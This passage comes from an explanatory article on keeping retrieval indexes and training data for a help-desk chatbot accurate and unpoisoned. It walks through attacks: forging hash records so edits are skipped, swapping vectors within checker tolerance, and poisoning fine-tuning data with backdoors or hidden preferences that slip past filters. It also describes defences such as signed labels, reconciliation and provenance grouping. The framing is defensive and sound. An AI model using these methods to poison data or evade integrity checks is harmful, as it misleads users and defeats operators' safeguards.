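identifier there, different hash     -> delete the old passages, embed the new text
identifier there, same hash          -> skip the document
```

An optional strategy also deletes every document that the store lists but the current run did not supply.

LangChain, a similar library, has a "record manager" that stores a hash of each passage's text and metadata, the time of writing and the source's identifier. According to LangChain's *index*, the default setting deletes nothing, so the old version of an edited passage stays beside the new one. The "incremental" setting deletes old passages from any source that appears in the current run. Only the "full" setting removes passages whose source has disappeared, and it needs the entire collection each time. If the company gave it only the night's 40 changed articles,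 it would delete the passages of the other 9,960. *Indexing modes*, from the workplace search company Glean, likewise says that incremental runs do not pass on deletions and that it is never safe to run only part of a full crawl.

LangChain writes the new version of a passage before it deletes the old one, so a customer may briefly get both. LlamaIndex's code deletes the old version first, so a customer may briefly get neither.

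### When the record is wrong

LangChain's source code checks the record manager, not the index, to determine whether a passage already exists. LlamaIndex relies on its document store in the same way. These records are pipeline state, and an intruder who edits them can control the next run as effectively as one who moves the cursor.

Suppose the manufacturer extends the kettle's warranty from two years to three, and an editor updates article 4821 at 17:00. Before the job starts at 22:00, an intruder computes the hash of the new article and writes it into the document store. LlamaIndex finds matching hashes and skips the article. The index still lists a two-year warranty, and once the cursor has moved past the edit, no later run will request the article.

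The same trick has a different effect on LangChain's incremental setting. If the intruder adds the new warranty passage's hash to the record manager, the job treats the passage as already indexed and skips it. It then deletes the old passage as out of date, which leaves the chatbot with no warranty passage. Both outcomes follow from the libraries' code, not from a reported attack.

A fault can have a similar effect. Another LlamaIndex strategy, which only checks for duplicates, records a document's hash before embedding its text. If the store saved the hash and the embedding service then failed, the next run would skip the document even though it never reached the index.

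Withdrawn articles cause the opposite problem, because their text can stay searchable. If the help desk deletes a dangerous descaling instruction, the nightly job misses the deletion. A weekly full clean-up would remove the passages, but only if the record still lists them. It would miss them if someone had deleted their entry from the record, or restored the record from a backup made before the article was indexed. LangChain warns users not to start with an index that already has content, for the same reason.

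Source identifiers supply the credit below an answer, and they also determine which passages LangChain deletes when it updates an index. If the company had built its index with a loader that labelled every article "help-desk" instead of using the article's number, LangChain would treat the whole collection as one source. The next incremental run would then delete every passage not in that night's 40 articles.

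Access labels can go out of date without any change to the text. If the company restricts a repair guide to staff, a job that hashes only the text will not detect the change, and the chatbot will keep showing the guide to customers. LangChain's hash would change if the label were in the metadata. However, its default hash function is SHA-1, for which a determined attacker can produce two different texts with the same hash, so the company should choose SHA-256 instead.

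### A signed label for each passage

Because the update job doesn't check the index itself, the company needs evidence stored with each passage. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed seven widely used vector stores and found that none had a built-in check on the integrity of vectors. He proposes VectorPin, a signed label containing a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. A failed check shows whether the vector, text, model or signature is wrong, which helps staff decide whether to suspect an attack or a fault.

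For the company, a label might contain:

```json
{
  "record_id": "4821-2",
  "source": "help-desk/4821",
  "source_version": "2026-10-07T17:00:26Z",
  "access": "public",
  "text_hash": "91be4c07...",
  "vector_hash": "d26a13f8...",
  "model": "embedding-model-3"
}
```

In VectorPin, the record identifier is optional. Without it, an intruder could copy a passage and its valid label to another record, where the signature would still verify. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) protects each entry with a single MAC over its vector and text, checks the MAC when a user's session is set up, and starts a rollback if it doesn't match. The company would have to extend that MAC to cover the source and access label.

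*RAGShield* (2026) blocks documents that lack a valid attestation before they enter the index. But labels on individual passages can't show that a passage is missing, and the label on an old version stays valid after the source is edited.

### Comparing the source, the list and the index

To find missing and outdated passages, the company needs a signed list of everything the index should contain. The program that already compares all the articles once a week can also repeat the steps that strip and cut them. It then compares the hashes of the resulting passages with the list and with the passages actually in the index:

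| Help desk | Signed list | Index | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | Old text | Old text | The job missed an edit |
| New text | New text | Old text | The write failed, or someone changed the index afterwards |
| No article | Listed | Present | The job missed a withdrawal |
| No article | Not listed | Present | Someone wrote to the index directly, or the job lost its record |

The forged hash for article 4821 would appear in the first row. Comparing only the list and the index would miss it because both would still contain the old warranty.

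The list must cover everything the chatbot can read. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that stores passages alongside a graph of entities and relationships, with a description of each. Excluding documents missing from a list of hashes stopped every attack that worked through passages. The attacks that still succeeded all used the graph's descriptions, which the filter didn't cover. In another test, the wording of an unlisted amendment reached the language model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The filter also couldn't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, so someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

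### Why the text's hash says nothing about its vector

An intruder can replace a passage's vector without changing its text. If a passage about cleaning toasters had a vector close to the question "How long is the kettle's warranty?", the search would return it for that question. The text would match its hash, but the chatbot would have the wrong evidence. If the intruder also controlled the signing key, the label would be valid too.

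Vectors can also be wrong without an attack. If the company changed its embedding model, the texts would keep their hashes, and LangChain would not re-embed them unless someone set its "force_update" option. New questions would then have vectors from the new model, while old passages would still have vectors from the old one.

A checker verifies a stored vector by recomputing it from the source text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) found that the two vectors rarely match exactly, because different processors and batch sizes change the rounding. The checker therefore accepts a small angle between them, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

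Suppose the question about the warranty is 40 degrees from the correct passage and 45 degrees from the nearest competing passage, a margin of 5 degrees. If the checker accepts differences of up to 2.6 degrees, the attacker can move the competitor to 42.4 degrees, and the correct passage still ranks first. If it accepts up to 8.1 degrees, the competitor can reach 36.9 degrees and take first place. A question is exposed when its margin is smaller than the accepted angle, so the company can measure its exposure from past questions without attacking its own index.

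Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did this for two embedding models, using more than 3,000 questions for each where the correct passage normally came first:

| Accepted angle | Where the limit comes from | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | The same model on a different processor | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 2.6° | A similarity score of at least 0.999 | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 8.1° | A similarity score of at least 0.99 | 74.9% | 54.7% |
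| 25.3° | A faster 8-bit version of MiniLM | 100% | 98.4% |

These figures assume that the attacker knows the exact question. When the attacker knew only other questions about the same passage, the 2.6-degree limit left 4.5% and 2.3% exposed. The company should therefore recompute vectors at full precision with the original model and set the limit close to the differences it measures between its own machines.

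Another experiment ran an attack on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, with a local language model and 100 questions. The attack added a note saying the requested information was not available and gave it a vector that would bring it into the search results. Correct answers fell from 75 to 39 with the 25.3-degree limit, but only to 74 with the 2.6-degree limit, because such a small shift rarely brought an unrelated note into the results.

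Many vector stores compress their vectors, which makes this comparison much weaker. One method, product quantisation, replaces each section of a vector with the number of the closest entry in a shared codebook. In a test on 57,638 documents, unaltered vectors differed from their compressed versions by up to 38 degrees. The researchers altered 60 vectors within that limit, and all 60 passed the check. The attacker's document came first for a quarter of the target questions.

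The remedy is for the checker to compress the recomputed vector too and compare the codebook numbers. It accepts a neighbouring number only if its own result falls almost exactly midway between two codebook entries, and then stores its own number instead of the one it received. This method caught all 60 altered vectors and accepted every honestly computed one in samples from three kinds of machine. The codebook must come from a trusted source. The researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, though they have published their code and data.

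Recomputing a sample can reveal widespread faults. If 1% of the company's 30,000 vectors came from the wrong model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. If an intruder had changed a single vector, the sample would have a 1% chance of including it. On an Apple laptop's processor, MiniLM took 277 seconds for the 57,638 documents, which suggests about two and a half minutes for the company's whole index. The larger BGE-M3 model would take a little over an hour and a half. At this size, the company can recompute every vector once a week.

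### What the checks add to a query

Wanger suggests verifying each retrieved passage's label before the passage reaches the language model, and withholding any passage that fails. An ordinary server can verify thousands of signatures a second, so checking five passages should take about a millisecond or less. The check would catch a change made since the last weekly comparison.

Recomputing the vectors of those five passages takes longer. On the laptop, it would take about 24 milliseconds with MiniLM and nearly a second with BGE-M3, based on timings the researchers measured in large batches. They recommend recomputing vectors when data arrives or in periodic checks instead. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight passages a second while the language model was running slowed its output by 23–31%.

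If a supplier hosts the index, the company may also want evidence that the supplier ran the search honestly. In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the supplier publishes a commitment to each version of the collection, a fixed value that it can't later match to different contents. When the company challenges a result, the supplier produces a zero-knowledge proof that the search over that version gave exactly those passages. Ordinary queries don't have to wait for a proof. The prototype made proofs up to 22 times faster than a simpler design, and checking one took milliseconds. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026), the supplier instead sends the relevant part of a signed Merkle tree, and the company's program repeats the search on it. Neither method detects a false passage that was already in the committed collection.

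Checks on content vary much more in how long they take. The anomaly detector for military policy documents in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) adds 7 milliseconds per mission. The second layer of *RAGuard* (2026) generates an answer from all the passages, then generates another with each passage left out in turn, to see which passage changes the answer.

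| Check on an answer that uses five passages | Added work or time |
|---|---|
| Verify signed labels | About a millisecond or less (estimate) |
| Recompute vectors on a laptop | About 24 ms with MiniLM; nearly 1 s with BGE-M3 |
| Prove the search, as in Qiu and colleagues | None unless someone asks; then milliseconds to check the proof |
| Leave out each passage, as in *RAGuard* | Six generated answers instead of one |

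Most of these figures come from the people who built the checks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, placed 47 studies, 40% of its total, in a category covering poisoning, injected instructions and provenance. It raised little concern about how 51% of those studies tested their defences against attackers who adapt to them. It also found that defences that seem to work against fixed queries often fail against such attackers.

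The company should also log which passages the model received for each answer. If a passage turns out to be false, the company can then find the customers who may have received wrong advice. The logged passages may differ from what the model used. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the documents an answer cites from those that affected it.

### Removing a withdrawn article

When the manufacturer withdraws the descaling instruction, the company can use the source identifier to find and delete all the article's passages and vectors, along with any summaries or stored answers made from them. It should mark the article as withdrawn in the signed list so that a later reload doesn't add it again.

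Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost Echoes* that deleting a record kept it out of the top 40 search results in all 270 trials on five vector stores. They also claim that a deleted record continues to influence the search, because the top five results changed more after they deleted the best match than after they deleted a similar record. This comparison doesn't establish a lasting influence. Removing the best match always brings in another result, but the similar record was outside the top five, so deleting it was unlikely to change those results.

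A deleted vector may still be on the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a common vector store, and recovered all 500 vectors from its files. In a test on 98 biographies, a model that turns vectors back into text recovered about a quarter of the names and nearly half of the places. This hardly matters for the descaling instruction, because the chatbot can no longer find it, but a leftover vector from an article that contains a customer's name and address could breach data-protection law.

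Their remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and left nothing they could recover. The key must be unrecoverable, and they warn that an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a widely used database, can leave it readable on the disk. A backup from before the withdrawal also holds readable vectors unless the company encrypted them before making the backup.

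## What can pass every check and still be poisoned?

Hashes, signatures and signed lists can't show that the first copy of the data was accurate. If a manufacturer's article contained a false warranty from the start, it will pass all of these checks.

### Valid signatures on harmful data

Some website owners deliberately feed false material to crawlers. Those who object to AI training can forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code containing errors, and the crawler then receives the errors from the owner's genuine domain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked 322 of the service's documents by hand and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them. They also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that several large training datasets draw on, and found 564 distinct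 documents from three addresses running such tools, including traps that keep a crawler busy with endless generated pages. One page from a trap had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. A hash made when Common Crawl stored these pages will still match, because the errors were already there. The study does not show that any model learned from these pages.

A supplier may be dishonest, or honest and deceived. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers contributors who submit poisoned examples to a shared training set. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poisoned training data that developers have a reason to accept because it promises higher test scores. The kettle manufacturer would be a deceived supplier if it signed version 12 without knowing that an intruder had altered it. An intruder who took over the manufacturer's signing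 account could also issue a false version 13, which would pass the company's checks of signer, hashes, version and source.

An approved program can also turn true records into false ones. When the help desk switched from years to months, the company's own pipeline produced the 24-year warranty, and a signed record of that step would have been accurate. If a language model writes the training questions, poison in that model could spread to the new data. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that this rarely happens with common attacks, because at most 0.24% of the questions in four datasets touched on the poisoned subject. The paper's own attack was designed to spread through generated data, and it did.

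### Check the content or the source?

The case for checking content is that harm comes from what a model learns from a record, regardless of who signed it. A good filter would catch a false warranty whether it came from a stolen key, a lying supplier or a typing error. Filtering needs no cooperation from suppliers and works on unsigned web pages. If the filter misses something, training methods that limit the influence of a few bad records can reduce the harm, and tests of the finished model can find it.

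Checking origin helps because attackers can reword a text until it passes a filter, but they can usually write to only a few sources. Stokes and colleagues chose authentication and provenance as an alternative to detection algorithms. Origin records also narrow a search. If the company finds one false answer from the manufacturer's collection, it can start with the other 599 records instead of reading all 10,600 in the training set. At a minute each, that takes 10 hours instead of 177. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes how to trace a particular wrong output back to the training examples responsible. Provenance logs can then identify who supplied them. If the supplier signed the records, it can't easily deny having sent them, and the company can enforce its contract.

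### When filters work

Filters can work very well against poison that leaves the kind of trace they are built to detect. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to disguise its poisoned texts, and when it ran a standard quality classifier on them, the classifier rated every one as low quality.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, built a filter for a harder case, fine-tuning data with hidden triggers. For each example, it calculates the gradient, the change that the example would make to part of the model. It then splits this change into directions and measures how evenly its strength is spread among them. The researchers expect a clean example to reinforce a few existing directions, and a poisoned one to spread its effect because it must also teach the trigger. With four directions instead of the 16 they used, the calculation looks like this:

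```text
p = each direction's share of the total strength
score = -(sum of p x log p) / log(number of directions)

shares 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05     score 0.42     keep
shares 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10     score 0.92     remove
```

The filter normally places its cutoff in the gap between low and high scores, and uses 0.7 if it finds no clear gap. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, an open model, using four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. The attacks succeeded in about 50% to 99.5% of tests without a filter and in none with it. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

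The filter also removed clean data. Judging from the reported scores, 42–47% of the examples it removed from one dataset, WebQA, were harmless, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. The filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so checking the company's 10,000 pairs would take three to eight minutes. But all four attacks taught the model to add the same kind of output, an invitation to click a malicious link. A pair that simply gives the wrong warranty contains no trigger, and the experiment doesn't show how the filter would score it.

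A filter can remove nearly all the poison in a dataset and still leave enough for an attack. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter for voice recordings removed over 98% of the poison in most cases and at most 8% of the clean data. In one test, it removed 99% of the poison but left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate.

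### When filters fail

A useful filter must remove a larger share of the poison than of the clean data, since deleting records at random removes equal shares of both. Filters in several recent tests failed to do this. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a filter that removes text a language model predicts poorly. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss, or prediction error, removed only 48% of the poison.

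In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a filter for hard-to-predict text, allowed to flag up to 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in the MMLU benchmark. The poisoned questions were easier to predict than the clean ones, and the model's loss on their answers was also lower. A filter for unusually low loss could have separated the two groups well, but a defender would have needed to know in advance to look for low loss rather than high.

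Junk filters mainly check a text's form. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the published cleaning procedure for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 93.6% of the poisoned code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of crawler-trap text from 16.4% to 91.9%. Language models were also poor substitutes for human checkers. Six models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

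*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. It then tried to detect them with three anomaly detectors, in several configurations, and with a language model that judged each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary mathematics exercises.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the broadest failure in *Phantom Transfer*. Their poisoned data consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, but a model trained on it develops a preference for a chosen person, country or religion. They first tested their filters on an older attack with a visible trigger, and a word-frequency test and a language-model judge each found all the poison. On the new data, no filter in their main comparison flagged more than 6%, close to the false-alarm rate on clean data.

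They then trained GPT-4.1, a commercial model, on what was left and asked it 50 versions of "name your favourite". It named the attacker's choice this often:

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Remove what a fully informed judge flags | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Have another model reword every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

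Models trained on clean data hardly ever gave these answers. The judge in the second row was a language model given details of how the attack worked and what it promoted. The datasets in these tests contained only poisoned answers, so a filter that looks for a suspicious minority had no clean majority to compare against. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

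Testing the finished model gave mixed results. Asking it directly about its preferences made a judge suspicious in every evaluation of the simpler attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, and an automated audit barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. In 2025, NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK had already described filtering as a best-effort task for which nobody could yet prescribe precise methods.

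### Comparing models with and without a source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), used provenance to decide which records to test together. They assumed that an attacker would control some sources but not all, and could not forge the origin records. For the company, the method would work like this:

```text
train model 1 on all the untrusted data
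train model 2 on the same data without manufacturer A
test both on questions with trusted answers
    model 2 is better    -> remove manufacturer A's data
repeat for each manufacturer
```

One bad record may change a model too little to measure, but all the bad records from one source may together have a visible effect. Testing records in groups by source also requires training far fewer models than RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), an earlier defence that tests records one at a time.

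The researchers simulated a network of sensors feeding a small classifier that sorted points into two groups. Every compromised device sent only poison and every honest one sent only good data. With 200 poisoned points from two of twelve devices, the method needed at least 120 trusted points to improve on no defence, and with 280 it came close to perfect detection. Further tests varied the number of points from each device and the share of devices under the attacker's control:

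| Points per device | Devices compromised | Accuracy without defence | With RONI | With grouping by origin | With all poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

In the third row, the model was less accurate with the defence than without it. The researchers warn that wrongly removing a whole group can do a lot of harm.

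In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), Baracaldo and colleagues first measured how much accuracy changed when they removed honest data. They then rejected a source only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change in these trials plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted data points, this improved method generally helped even when 70% of the data was poisoned.

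A company without trusted answers can divide each source's records between training and testing, but it must not use a source's own test records to judge that source. In a 2017 simulation, removing a source's poison from the training data seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained poison from the same source. Once the researchers excluded that source's test records too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Two sources working together can defeat this correction if one supplies test records that make the other look useful. The 2018 paper proposes rechecking the accepted sources each time the method rejects another, which requires many more training runs. In the measured results without trusted data, the method stopped helping once poison reached 25% of the total, although the paper's discussion of related work claims that it still helps at that level.

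These experiments used small classifiers and attacks that reduced overall accuracy. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, as happened with the poisoned Pythia models, so this comparison would not detect it. A single false warranty would also be hard to detect. If one of 300 trusted questions concerned the kettle, correcting the answer would improve accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

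*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, presents a content-based method that groups examples by the internal activity they produce in a model. When Draganov and colleagues tried activation clustering on *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's choice in 30–64% of answers. None of the 11 defences they tested grouped data by origin, so their results don't show whether doing so would have worked better.

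The attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Limiting each supplier's share of the training data should therefore weaken it, but would not stop backdoors that need only a fixed number of examples. The company could also train models with and without each supplier's data and compare the models' stated preferences as well as their accuracy.

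The six agencies recommend training several models and taking a majority vote, which can work better if the company knows where its data came from. Suppose 450 of the company's 10,000 pairs contain a backdoor, and all 450 come from one manufacturer. If the company divides the pairs at random among five models, each model receives about 90 of the poisoned pairs, enough to implant the backdoor in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment. If it keeps each supplier's pairs together, only one model receives the poisoned pairs, and the other four can outvote it. This doesn't work for facts that only one supplier provides, such as the kettle's warranty, because the other four models never learned them.

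### Telling drift from attack

The six agencies base their rule of thumb about slow and abrupt change on the idea that attackers often want a large effect quickly. This makes sense for an intruder who expects to lose a stolen login by morning or must make an edit just before a snapshot. The rule also fits a model that declines gradually as customers start asking about newer kettles. But a company merger can alter the data overnight, and the agencies list mergers, along with changes of units, as a cause of drift.

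A patient attacker can stay within normal variation. Suppose someone with a manufacturer's login adds three false edits a night to the help desk's usual 40, which is well within the normal nightly variation. After 30 nights the attacker has placed 90 poisoned pairs, and no single night looked unusual. Long-term totals, especially by source, make the pattern easier to see:

| Edits over 30 nights | Normal total | Usual variation | Total with the attack |
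|---|---|---|---|
| Whole help desk | 1,200 | ±35 | 1,290 |
| This manufacturer, normally one a night | 30 | ±5 | 120 |

The company should compare each source with a fixed earlier period. If it compares only this week with last week, a slow attack becomes part of the baseline. An attacker could still be harder to detect if they used a busy staff editor's login or falsified articles that were due for an edit anyway.

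An intruder who moves the cursor past a few edits each day can imitate drift even more closely. The agencies' usual remedy for drift is to retrain on current data, but here retraining would use the same incomplete data. The company needs to compare the help desk's records with what the pipeline loaded before deciding that the model is merely out of date.

### What strict origin rules cost

A rule that accepts only signed data from approved sources also excludes good data. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded 62% of the images still online in Conceptual Captions, mostly for harmless reasons. Removing whole groups discards even more good data because real suppliers, unlike the simulated sensors, are rarely all good or all bad. If one of the manufacturer's 600 answers is false, rejecting the whole collection loses 599 useful ones.

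Honest suppliers will also fail statistical tests by chance. If the changes in accuracy follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources, or about three of 20 honest manufacturers, will exceed the 2018 paper's limit of one standard deviation. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a content filter for multimodal training data, warns that filtering can remove more from some sources than others and change the makeup of the dataset, and that a removal doesn't prove the contributor acted maliciously. The company should ask a supplier for an explanation before accusing it.

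Small contributors are at a disadvantage. A repair shop that sends ten answers has too little effect on a model for the company to measure, and it may not have the staff to manage signing keys. But accepting contributions from anyone without checks is risky, because an attacker could open 90 anonymous accounts and submit one poisoned pair from each, and grouping by account would not detect the attack. The company can keep small and anonymous contributions in a separate group and have a person read every record, which is practical as long as the group stays small.

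Origin records can expose the people who supply data. Baracaldo and colleagues mention user IDs, locations and timestamps as possible provenance data. If every editor signs every revision in an append-only ledger, the company will have a permanent record of who was working at, for example, 21:14 on 5 October. The help-desk supplier could instead give each editor a code and keep the names itself. The company could still group edits by author and ask the supplier to investigate a suspicious one. However, it would have to trust the supplier to assign the codes correctly, and nobody could trace an author once the supplier deleted the names.
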